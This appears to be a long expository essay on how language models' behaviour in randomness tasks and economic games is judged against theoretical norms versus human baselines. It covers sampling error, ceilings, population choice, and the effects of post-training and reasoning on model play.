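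In *Randomness in binary sequences*, Reimers (2017) traces both the hot-hand error and the waiting times to the clustering of streaks. He compares it to a grocer who gives you four apples every day and, at random, either no oranges or eight. You receive equal numbers of apples and oranges in the long run, but your bag is 100% apples on half the days and 33% on the rest, so the average daily share of apples is 67%. An evaluator can guard against such surprises by simulating as many fair-coin sequences as the model produced, of the same length, and running the same calculation on both sets.

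### Selfish and fair players in the ultimatum game

With coin flips, the parties at least agree that the coin is fair, but in economic games the baseline also depends on what the players want.

Suppose two players split $10 in the ultimatum game, where offers must be in whole dollars. If both care only about their own money, the second player should accept any positive offer, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. The first player expects this and offers $1. But in experiments, people offer about 40% of the money on average and often reject low offers.

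An evaluator who uses the selfish equilibrium as the baseline would call an offer of $4 a deviation of $3. Whether it is one depends on the players' preferences. The formula with an envy parameter α and a guilt parameter β, which Ross and colleagues used to describe language models, comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999. Under this formula, the second player accepts an offer of s dollars, up to half of the total, if s − α·(10 − 2s) is at least zero, which means that

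s ≥ 10α/(1 + 2α).

Each extra dollar the first player offers costs him $1 and reduces his guilt by 2β. If β is less than one half, his best offer is the smallest amount the other player will accept. If we allow offers in fractions of a dollar and assume he knows α, the equilibrium offers are as follows.

| Second player's envy (α) | Equilibrium offer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing |
| 0.5 | $2.50 |
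| 1 | $3.33 |
| 2 | $4.00 |
| 5 | $4.55 |

If β is more than one half, the first player offers $5 whatever α is. Even if the first player is completely selfish, the typical human offer of $4 is exactly the equilibrium when the second player's α is 2, but it is far from the equilibrium when the second player is also selfish. A model that offers $4 may therefore care about fairness, or it may expect the other player to reject anything less.

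The formula can also account for rejected offers if the first player doesn't know α. Suppose 80% of second players accept anything above zero and 20% reject anything under $4. A selfish first player earns $9 × 0.8 = $7.20 on average by offering $1, and $6 for certain by offering $4. He should therefore offer $1, and one in five of these offers will be rejected. If the two types are equally common, a $1 offer earns $4.50 on average, so he should offer $4.

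A theory with adjustable preferences can fit a wide range of behaviour, but it still rules some out. Some value of α makes almost any offer below $5 an equilibrium, so the offer alone can't show that a player is irrational. However, no value of α explains why a player would reject $3 and accept $2, and no values of α and β make it worthwhile to offer $6 to someone who would accept $5. Researchers can also estimate α from a model's rejections in one game and check whether it predicts the model's choices in another. The equilibrium of the 11–20 game also assumes that players care only about their own money, and an evaluator could test that assumption in the same way.

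### The debate about human rationality

Long before language models, psychologists and philosophers disputed whether a deviation from a norm counts against the person or against the norm. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. J. Cohen argued that the rules of good reasoning rest on people's considered intuitions, so no experiment could show that people's basic capacity to reason is faulty. In his view, when an experimenter finds a widespread "error", the participants may have been careless or lacked mathematical training, or the experimenter may have applied the wrong rule. Research on the hot hand is a good example of experimenters applying the wrong rule.

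People can stand by a bad rule after careful thought, which is a problem for Cohen's argument. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had raised this problem in 1980, with the gambler's fallacy as one of their examples. If considered intuitions determined which rules are good, the fallacy would be a good rule for anyone who sincerely accepted it, even though it would not help them predict a roulette wheel.

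In a 1996 exchange, Gerd Gigerenzer argued with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky over specific norms. One of their examples was Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer objected that the conjunction rule doesn't account for what people take the question to mean. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean "plausible", and some statisticians deny that a single event has a probability. When researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the mistake of giving the second group the higher number.

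In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had reported the effect of such wording themselves, and that people also make errors when judging frequencies. A betting experiment they had published in 1983 is a more direct answer to the point about language, because players didn't have to interpret the word "probable" to see which bet was better. Players chose a sequence and won money if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't be more likely to appear.

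Gigerenzer also complained that explanations such as "people judge by what looks representative" were too vague to be proved wrong. In response, Reimers and colleagues broke representativeness down into measurable properties of a sequence, which predicted people's judgements better than the true probabilities did.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence that could decide between norms. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), they reported that the same people tended to make errors across different problems, which careless slips alone would not explain. On many of the disputed problems, people with higher college entrance test scores were also more likely to give the textbook answer, and they took this as evidence for the textbook norm. On some problems they found no such relationship, which gave them more reason to doubt the norm in those cases.

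But test scores partly reflect having been taught the same textbook norms, and able people can share a mistake. Miller and Sanjurjo talked to researchers and surveyed students, and found that almost all of them mistakenly believed a coin's average share of heads after a head should be 50%.

In *Subtracting "Ought" from "Is"* (2011), Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans argued that psychologists should describe how people reason without judging how well they do it. When two norms conflict, they argued, data on how people reason can't determine how they should reason. Psychologists should use logic and probability theory only where these help describe reasoning. For language models, this would keep human baselines but remove theoretical baselines as standards of good behaviour.

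However, people who depend on an answer need to know whether it is right. If two models are given the same test result and one estimates a 10% chance that the patient has a disease while the other estimates 80%, the doctor needs to know which figure to act on, and she won't learn that from an accurate description of how each model reached its answer.

### How one benchmark chooses its norms

Researchers who score the rationality of language models have to take a side in these disputes for each test. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled dozens of tests from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and the study of groups. They tested models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 2, and concluded that models are highly rational overall, especially the larger ones.

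Some of their norms are formal rules. A model loses marks if it commits the gambler's fallacy or judges a combination of events more likely than one of its parts. Other norms come from questionnaires, including one that measures how much the respondent enjoys thinking, which neither probability theory nor decision theory requires. The economics tests also cover attitudes to risk and patience, for which standard theory sets no correct level.

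The standard also changes between games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with one round or a fixed number of rounds, Zhou and colleagues treat a higher rate of defection as more rational, because defection is the equilibrium. When the game has no fixed end, they score how close the players come to the highest possible payoffs, which rewards cooperation. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium in that game, so two models that always defect could follow an equilibrium and still get a low score. Zhou and colleagues separate the two standards, calling the first interpersonal rationality and the second collective rationality. A single overall score would combine standards that can favour opposite behaviour.

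We can test the choice of norm for the game with a fixed number of rounds. The argument for constant defection starts with the last round, where there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect then as well, and so on back to the first round. This assumes that each player is sure the other cares only about points and will reason in the same way.

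Suppose there are ten rounds, with the payoffs that Zheng and colleagues used: 65 points each for mutual cooperation, 35 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 100 for the defector and 10 for the other. Suppose the opponent either always defects or cooperates until you defect. You could always defect, or you could cooperate as long as the opponent does and defect in round ten.

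| Your strategy | Opponent always defects | Opponent cooperates until you defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 350 | 415 |
| Cooperate until round ten | 325 | 685 |

Cooperation loses 25 points against the first opponent and gains 270 against the second, so it is the better strategy if the chance of meeting the second is more than 25/295, or about 8.5%. In the benchmark, the opponents were copies of the same model, and Zhou and colleagues found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people are. A model that predicted some cooperation might have good reason to cooperate too, but it would lose marks for doing so.

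The norm for a single round is harder to challenge, because defecting earns more points whatever the opponent does. But if two copies of a model get identical prompts and always give identical answers, either both cooperate and earn 65 points each, or both defect and earn 35 each. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes cooperation rational, since neither copy's choice causes the other's.

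Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, make the dependence on preferences explicit by defining a model's irrationality as the difference between the best achievable score on a given utility function and the score of the model's actual answers. In mathematics, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the best achievable score is clear. For open-ended conversation, they have another model judge the answers and use DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers as a stand-in for rational ones, assuming that a stronger model is closer to the ideal. This resembles Stanovich and West's use of high scorers and has a similar weakness.

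On one set of conversations, changing only the judge, and therefore the utility function, made Qwen2.5-7B appear about six times as irrational. It fell short of the stand-in by 0.034 when it judged the answers itself and by 0.208 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged them. The second judge may have scored the stand-in's answers higher because both models belong to the DeepSeek family.

### When the prompt fixes the distribution

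None of these objections applies when the prompt states the distribution. In the experiment with the guard and the four servers, for example, the model is instructed to use equal probabilities, so equal probabilities are correct whatever the servers are worth.

If a user asks for independent flips of a fair coin, the model should be as likely to continue HHH with a head as with a tail. People's finite experience doesn't justify a different distribution, however rarely they see HHHH. The evaluator still has to calculate the expected results correctly, but she doesn't have to decide whether average counts or first appearances are the better measure of randomness, because a model that produces independent 50/50 flips will match a fair coin on both.

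## Whether human data make a dependable standard

Using a human baseline avoids arguments about norms, because it only records what people did. But the data come from a particular group given one set of instructions. Another group might answer differently by chance, or because its members or instructions differed.

### How far apart two groups would be by chance

If a second group of 108 students from the same population had played the 11–20 money request game, their choices would not have matched the first group's exactly. We can estimate how much to expect the two groups to differ by treating the first group's percentages as the population's true percentages.

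If a share p of the population makes a given request, the difference between the shares in two groups of n people roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The average size of such a difference is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected total variation distance is half the sum of these averages over all ten requests:

½ · Σ √(4p(1 − p)/(πn))

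For a request of 17, p is 0.32, so the two groups' shares would differ by about 5 percentage points on average. The ten expected differences add up to 26 points, so the expected distance is 0.13.

A model that imitated the students perfectly would therefore still score an average distance of about 0.13 from them if it played 108 times. That distance would fall to 0.10 with 1,000 runs and 0.09 with unlimited runs. The remaining 0.09 comes from the small number of students, and reducing it to 0.03 would take about 1,000 students.

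The equilibrium's distance of 0.43 is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in this game could be. Arad and Rubinstein's two modified versions had 72 and 53 players, and the two groups' choices were about 0.11 apart. Two groups of those sizes from a single population would differ by about 0.15 by chance, so the result gives no reason to think people treated the two versions differently.

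### Split-half ceilings

Researchers can also estimate this noise directly from the data. They randomly split the participants into halves, measure the distance between the halves, and average over many splits. For the 108 students, this split-half distance should be about 0.19. It is larger than 0.13 because each half has only 54 people, and dividing by √2 corrects for this.

When a higher score is better, as with a correlation, the same method gives a *ceiling*, the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Suppose researchers record the percentage of people who choose the first option on each of many questions, and the percentages from the two halves of the sample correlate at r = 0.6. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates that two full-sized groups would correlate at 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A model that predicted the population's true percentages would then correlate with the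 observed ones at about √0.75 = 0.87, so a model that scores 0.80 is only about 0.07 below the ceiling.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used a related ceiling. They asked people and 46 models short questions about everyday events, such as whether coffee on a table gets warmer or colder when somebody turns on the stove. They then compared how well the average participant and the model Gemma 4 12B predicted each individual's answers. In 15 of 22 sets of questions, they found no significant difference between the two, but each set had only about 20 questions, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

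### Completeness

A ceiling also shows how much of people's behaviour a theory fails to capture. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, tested how well existing theories predict the coin flips that people make up. Participants wrote strings of eight flips, and the researchers used each theory to predict the probability that the eighth flip was heads, given the first seven. The error was the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, as in Van Koevering and Kleinberg's test.

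Always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.25. The best theory, in which people tend to avoid repeating recent outcomes, had an error of 0.2492. That is almost no progress towards a perfect score of zero, which no one could reach because people are not that predictable.

To estimate the lowest possible error, the researchers made a table of all 128 possible openings of seven flips. For each one, they recorded how often people continued with heads in one part of the data, then used these frequencies to predict the rest. The error was 0.2439. They define *completeness* as the share of the possible improvement that a theory achieves:

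completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best) = (0.25 − 0.2492) / (0.25 − 0.2439) ≈ 13%

Here the E terms are the average errors of random guessing, the theory and the lookup table, in that order. The second task was to tell people's strings from a real coin's, and the best theory reached 15% on it. A decision tree with only two parameters reached 38% and 53% on the two tasks, so the theories missed patterns that are fairly easy to find.

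An evaluator could replace the theory with a language model's flips. A score of 0% would mean that the flips predict people no better than a fair coin does, and 100% that they predict people as well as other people's data do. The score would be negative for a model that alternates 68% of the time, as GPT-4 did in one of Van Koevering and Kleinberg's tests. The participants here alternated only 52.7% of the time, so predicting a switch with 68% probability gives an average squared error of 0.527 × 0.32² + 0.473 × 0.68² ≈ 0.273, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. Both the model and the participants switch more often than a fair coin would, but the model does so by such a large margin that the coin predicts the participants better.

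The lookup table needs a lot of data. Kleinberg and colleagues had 21,975 strings, or about 170 for each opening. With strings of 20 flips, there would be 524,288 possible openings, about 24 for every string they collected.

### Two human baselines for the same coin

These participants were also noticeably more random than those in the older experiments that researchers usually cite.

| | Fair coin | Older experiments | Kleinberg and colleagues |
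|---|---|---|---|
| Heads after three heads | 50% | 30% | 48% |
| Heads after three tails | 50% | 70% | 52% |
| Alternation rate | 50% | About 60% | 53% |
| Heads on the first flip | 50% | About 80% | 57% |

The choice between the two human baselines can reverse a conclusion about a model. A model that alternates 55% of the time avoids streaks less than people did in the older data, but slightly more than people did in the newer data. Qwen 2.5's single flips came up heads 81% of the time, which almost exactly matches the older human figure but differs from the newer one by 24 percentage points.

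With this many strings, sampling error can't explain such large gaps, but the procedure may explain some of them. Kleinberg and colleagues told participants that they would be paid only if a program could not identify their flips as human-made, which gave them a reason to suppress their habits. Most participants also wrote 50 strings, and someone who has started several with heads may start the next with tails for variety. The researchers also removed 167 of 638 participants for repeating the same string in more than five rounds, though their main results were similar under other exclusion rules.

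### Tests that are too lenient or too strict

A test with few human participants can make a model look more human than it is. Suppose a model requests 17 shekels 45% of the time, while the true figure for people is 32%. A test that compares 1,000 runs of the model with 108 people would miss this 13-point difference about one time in five. When the human sample is small, the lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the model matches people.

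Tests against an exact theory tend to have the opposite fault of detecting deviations too small to matter, because an evaluator can easily collect a huge sample from a model. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that it is fair in only about 5.5% of samples of 100 flips, but in practically all samples of 100,000.

The remedy is to report the size of the difference with a confidence interval and to decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate. A model matches if the whole interval lies within this tolerance and does not match if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the evaluator needs more data. The table assumes that the share of heads in each sample is exactly 51%.

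| Flips | 95% interval | Test against 50% | With a tolerance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.2–60.8% | Pass | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 47.9–54.1% | Pass | Undecided |
| 100,000 | 50.7–51.3% | Fail | Match |

The right tolerance depends on the use. A two-point deviation may be fine for deciding who bats first but ruinous for a casino. With a human baseline, the difference between two groups of people is a natural guide, since it makes little sense to require a model to match people more closely than they match one another. The evaluator should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that a favoured model meets.

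The tolerance also determines how many people to recruit. If the tolerance in the money request game is 0.1 and the baseline has 108 people, a perfect imitation with 1,000 runs would differ from the baseline by more than the tolerance nearly half the time.

Some researchers test for resemblance instead of difference, so a significant result is evidence that the model is like people. Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, asked people and an OpenAI model how strong somebody must be to count as "strong" on a scale where 50 is about average. They sorted the answers into 11 bins and found that, for every sentence about strength that contained no negation, the model's distribution was closer to people's than random rearrangements of the bins were. But a model can pass this test just by putting most of its probability in roughly the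 right region.

The baseline for each sentence also came from only 29 or 30 people. Even if people's answers were spread evenly over just five of the bins, a sample of 30 would differ from the population by about 0.15 by chance. Lipkin and colleagues had adjusted the sharpness of the model's distributions to fit people's answers to the other sentences, so part of the resemblance came from the human data.

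### A thousand runs of one model

Gao and colleagues ran each of their eight models 1,000 times, but the 8,000 runs are not equivalent to 8,000 participants, because all the runs of one model are draws from a single distribution. Running a model more times measures its distribution more precisely but doesn't show how another model would answer.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If there are k groups with m answers each, and two answers from the same group have a correlation of ρ, the data are equivalent to about km/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers. If differences between models account for half the variation in requests, ρ is 0.5. For a claim about language models in general, 8,000 runs of eight models are then equivalent to 8,000/500.5, or about 16 independent answers. Doubling the number of models would double that figure, but more runs of the same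 models would barely change it. The estimate of 16 is also too high, because four of the eight models were versions of Llama.

Human data also contain fewer independent observations than responses when each person answers repeatedly. Kleinberg and colleagues had about 47 strings per person. If the correlation between strings from the same person (ρ) were 0.1, their 21,975 strings would give about as much information as 3,900 independent ones.

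People also have stable habits, unlike separate runs of a model. If 70% of participants say "heads", perhaps 70% of people always say it, or everybody says it 70% of the time. Data with one answer per person can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again can. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions to a second group, people who had got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again, so the errors were not just random slips. Runs of a model with the same prompt don't have lasting differences like these, because nothing carries over from one run to the next. A model could therefore match the human percentages for every question and still fail to simulate any individual.

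### Which people

A result described as "human" may hold for only some humans. Psychologists have long relied on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (*WEIRD*) societies. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with people from many countries. On psychological measures, the models' answers were an outlier in the cross-cultural data. On cognitive tasks, the models most resembled people from WEIRD societies, and the resemblance declined with distance from these populations (a correlation of −0.70).

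A model can be humanlike by an American baseline but not by a Kenyan one. In the word norms that Parikh used, two thirds of the US students named the United States first when listing countries. Students in Japan presumably would not, so a model that rarely names the United States might be closer to them.

The right population for a human baseline depends on the question, so averaging over the whole world would not be enough to make human data a dependable standard. For example, a firm that plans to sell insurance in Brazil needs a baseline of Brazilians, preferably ones who might buy insurance.

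### Norms from another experiment

Collecting new human data is expensive, so evaluators often reuse published figures. This is safe only if the task is the same, because small changes can greatly affect the results. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, 79% of people correctly answered that coffee on a table gets colder when somebody turns on the stove. When "stew" replaced "coffee" in the question, fewer than 1% did. Human norms for the coffee question would therefore be useless for the stew question.

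Small changes to a game's rules can also change how people play. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) notes that 12% of players requested 19 in the money request game, compared with 47% and 40% in two slightly modified versions.

Human data sometimes come from a game that shares only its name with the one given to the models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes an "11-20 Money Request" game in which, if the requests add up to more than 20, the player with the lower request receives it and the other gets nothing. This rule always applies, because nobody can request less than 11. The game has no bonus for undercutting by exactly one. The 108 students who supplied the human data played with that bonus, so their choices are not a suitable baseline. The stated equilibrium, in which both players request 15, doesn't fit these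 rules either, because players who tie split the money and either of them would do better by requesting 14.

Manning and Horton tested how well published human data predict behaviour in new games. They created four variants of Arad and Rubinstein's original game, with requests from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, and recruited online participants to play them. In some of these games, their simulated players predicted the participants' choices better than the most relevant of Arad and Rubinstein's data did. In one case, the simulation diverged from the participants' choices half as much as the older data. Arad and Rubinstein had studied economics students in Tel Aviv, while the new participants were online workers, so the change of game or the change of population could explain why the older data predicted poorly. Evaluators who reuse published human data usually change both as well.

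### Participants who use chatbots

Online participants are paid by the task, and some may let a chatbot answer for them. If that chatbot is the model under evaluation, the model will look more human than it is. When a fraction c of the supposedly human answers come from the model, its measured distance from the baseline is (1 − c) times the true distance. In the money request game, a model that always requests 19 is 0.88 from the students. If 30% of the participants had copied their answers from it, the measured distance would be 0.62.

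Studdiford and Lupyan checked whether any of their participants were bots. They recruited 162 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in January 2025, from a list that CloudResearch had screened. They excluded 20 who failed more than one of five attention checks or averaged less than a second per answer, which left 142. They then calculated how closely each participant's answers correlated with those of two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 27B. If some participants had been bots, their correlations might have formed a second peak at the high end. Hartigan's dip test, which checks for more than one peak, found no evidence of a second (p = 0.433).

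The result suggests that cheating was not widespread, but a few bots among 142 people would not make a visible second peak. People who used a chatbot for only some questions would blend in with the rest. Participants can't have used GPT-4.1 itself, which OpenAI did not release until April 2025, and a different chatbot's answers might not correlate closely with those of the two models. Studdiford and Lupyan add that AI agents have since made online data collection harder, so newer baselines need stronger checks.

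### Human results in the training data

Contamination can also occur in the other direction, when a model's training data include the experiment's results. A match with human behaviour may then show only that the model has memorised those results. Gao and colleagues checked for this by asking models to recite a game's instructions, but a model could have memorised the typical result without being able to recite the rules.

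Changing the rules is a more direct check, because a model relying on a remembered result may not react to the change as people do. However, the evaluator needs new human data for the changed version and still has to show that this version is not in the training data.

Manning and Horton think it is impossible in practice to guarantee that a model has never seen a given dataset. They therefore defined a large population of games in advance, tested a random sample of them on new participants, and drew conclusions only about that population. If the model has seen a few of the games, the sample should contain them in about the same proportion as the population does, so the estimate is still valid for that population, though not necessarily for other games.

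### What evaluators should report

Readers can judge a human baseline only if they know how the researchers obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI systems have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. These tests compare scores, not response distributions, but most of the standard's requirements for human baselines apply to both kinds of comparison.

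| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time spent on a typical question, and any problems |
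| If there is no human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Details that support the reason, and the main uncertainties in the comparison |

McCaslin and colleagues base several of these requirements on guidance on human baselines by Wei and colleagues (2025). They adopt its advice to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, guard against bias in recruitment, and report uncertainty for people as well as for models. They also cite its warning that researchers sometimes shorten a test for human participants to save money, which may make the results harder to compare.

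*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended information, but they reported many details inconsistently and all omitted a few. Academic papers can be inconsistent too. Studdiford and Lupyan give the size of their second group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.

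Cost is one reason human data can be sparse. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Evaluators who compare response distributions should go beyond the summary statistics STREAM asks for and publish the number of people who gave each answer, because two groups with the same average can have very different distributions. STREAM also recommends strong incentives, since people who don't try make a model look more dangerous by comparison. But a researcher studying how people normally make up coin flips may not want them to try harder than usual. If she pays them to fool a detector, she measures how random people can be when they make an effort.

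## What training does to a model's distance from each baseline

Further training doesn't change the theoretical baseline or the human data, but it might move the model closer to theory, closer to people or further from both. Researchers have mostly studied the effects of post-training and of better reasoning.

### 120 base models and their post-trained versions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, a March 2026 study by Eilam Shapira, Moshe Tennenholtz and Roi Reichart, tested 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and the same developer's post-trained version of it. The study compared how well the two models in each pair predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

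There were four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that can lose value each round. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. In the persuasion game, a seller sends messages about a product's quality and the buyer decides whether to buy, 20 times in a row. The fourth kind was ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players gain by choosing the same option but disagree about which one is better. The human players faced only language models, though they did not know this for certain.

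For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and history of the game, then read its token probabilities for the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They calculated the correlation between the probability of "accept" and what people did, counting 1 if the person accepted and 0 if not. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,416 single-round games and 1,001 choices between two lotteries. Many people had faced each of these problems, so the researchers compared the probability each model gave an option with the share of people who chose it.

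| Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| Single-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in multi-round games, but post-trained models won about 4.1 to 1 in single-round games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries.

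The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round, before there was any history, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining result is statistically significant. From the second round on, they lost 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8.

In some pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training reversed the correlation between the model's predictions and people's decisions. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation with people's bargaining decisions was 0.35 before post-training and −0.36 after. The post-trained version was more likely to accept the offers that people tended to reject.

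Prompt format doesn't explain the results. Base models received plain text and post-trained models received the chat format they were trained on, but base models still won about 5 to 1 when both received the same format, whether plain text or chat. Post-trained models also did no better when told to predict what a person would do.

### How the filters affect the count

Shapira and colleagues counted 235 of the 480 possible comparisons (120 model pairs in each of four kinds of game). They dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or if both models' correlations with people were below 0.3.

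The first filter makes sense because the probabilities mean little if the model would probably have written something else. The second removes cases where neither model predicts people well, which were less one-sided. Without any filters, base models still won 380 to 100, a ratio of 3.8 to 1 instead of 9.7 to 1.

The comparisons are also less independent than the significance tests assume, because 97 of the 235 involve Qwen models and some base models appear in more than one pair. However, base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen.

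The single-round result has a more serious problem. If the researchers applied the same filters, at least one model in each of the 71 remaining pairs should have a correlation of 0.3 or more, but their appendix lists none above 0.16 for any model on these games. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the 57 to 14 result is weaker evidence than the others.

The lottery result isn't uniform either. According to the appendix, the base model was ahead in 12 of the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters.

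### A high correlation without a match

A correlation measures whether a model's probability of accepting rises and falls with people's. It doesn't depend on the overall level, so a model can have a perfect correlation and still accept far more often than people do. The table shows how two invented models respond to three offers.

| Offer | People who accept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
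| Low | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Middle | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| High | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Average total variation distance from people | | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Model A would win the comparison, even though Model B's response distributions are much closer to people's. The study therefore shows that base models are better at predicting when people are more likely to accept, but it doesn't show that these models accept about as often as people do.

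The size of the correlations is also hard to interpret. No model reached 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation, but the researchers compared probabilities with single yes-or-no decisions, which even perfect knowledge of the probabilities can't predict exactly. If people accepted half of the offers 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, a model that gave exactly these probabilities would have a correlation of only 0.4. The researchers could not estimate the highest achievable correlation by asking a second group the same questions, because each decision in the multi-round games had its own history.

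### Behaviour that people endorse

Shapira and colleagues think post-training teaches models to predict the behaviour people endorse rather than how people actually behave. Annotators reward replies that are fair, cooperative and polite, but in long games people also bluff, hold grudges and retaliate.

A standard result about preference training shows how this could happen. If training maximises the annotators' reward while penalising the model for moving away from the base model, the ideal post-trained model gives an answer x the probability

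π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model forgives a cheating opponent 60% of the time and retaliates 40% of the time, as people do. If forgiving earns one more point of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiving by e², or about 7.4. The model then forgives 92% of the time.

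The post-trained models' wins on single-round games and lotteries suggest that training shifts models towards particular kinds of behaviour, and that this shift helps when people behave that way too. If post-training simply damaged the models, they should have lost on these tasks too.

In the single-round games, the Nash equilibrium probabilities had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices. The post-trained models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Post-trained models may therefore have predicted people better because they were closer to a theory that people roughly followed.

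But "normative" has two meanings in this account. Annotators approve of cooperation and fairness, while the Nash equilibrium is what players reach when each pursues their own payoff. The two agree in games where self-interest serves the common good, but conflict in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is to defect. If annotators reward cooperation, post-training should move a model *away* from the equilibrium in that game. A preference for approved behaviour therefore can't explain a general shift towards equilibrium. Familiarity with textbook games might, and Shapira and colleagues suggest it as a contributing factor.

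All of this concerns models that answer at once, with no chance to reason first.

### Better reasoning and equilibrium play

As models get better at reasoning, their answers can move closer to the theoretical baseline and further from the human one. In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 33. If they all work that out, the best guess is about 22, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. People's first guesses average about 37.

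Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, found that copies of GPT-3.5 started with guesses at or near 50, about 13 above the human average. Frontier models guessed around 18, about 19 below the human average, in a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues, as summarised by Teo (2026) in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. A model that improves steadily at this game would pass the human average on its way to the equilibrium, and an evaluator who tested it then would find it humanlike.

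Other studies have similar findings. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 frontier models from seven developers. In Teo's summary, these models defected in the last round of a game with a known end, as theory prescribes. But their rates of cooperation differed by a factor of up to 48, so better models don't converge on one standard in every respect.

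*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) adds a mathematical argument for expecting equilibrium play without special training. If two models predict each other's next moves from past play and respond well to those predictions, their play should eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. The conclusion depends on the models actually learning from past play.

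Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, temperature and other settings. In the guessing game, larger models mostly guessed lower among those with up to 14 billion parameters. But the 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, further from the equilibrium than people are.

The second game was a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a shared pot, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Each token contributed gains the group 0.6 tokens but loses the contributor 0.6, so the equilibrium is to contribute nothing. People start by giving about half, and their contributions fall towards the equilibrium by about 0.9 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, away from the equilibrium.

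The 32-billion-parameter model usually kept contributing even when the prompt said the round was the last. Its response to the other players' contributions was more humanlike. When Teo told it how much the others had given, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they gave, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 of people who cooperate conditionally. These are fairly small models from 2024, and Teo suggests that reasoning back from the last round may need a larger one.

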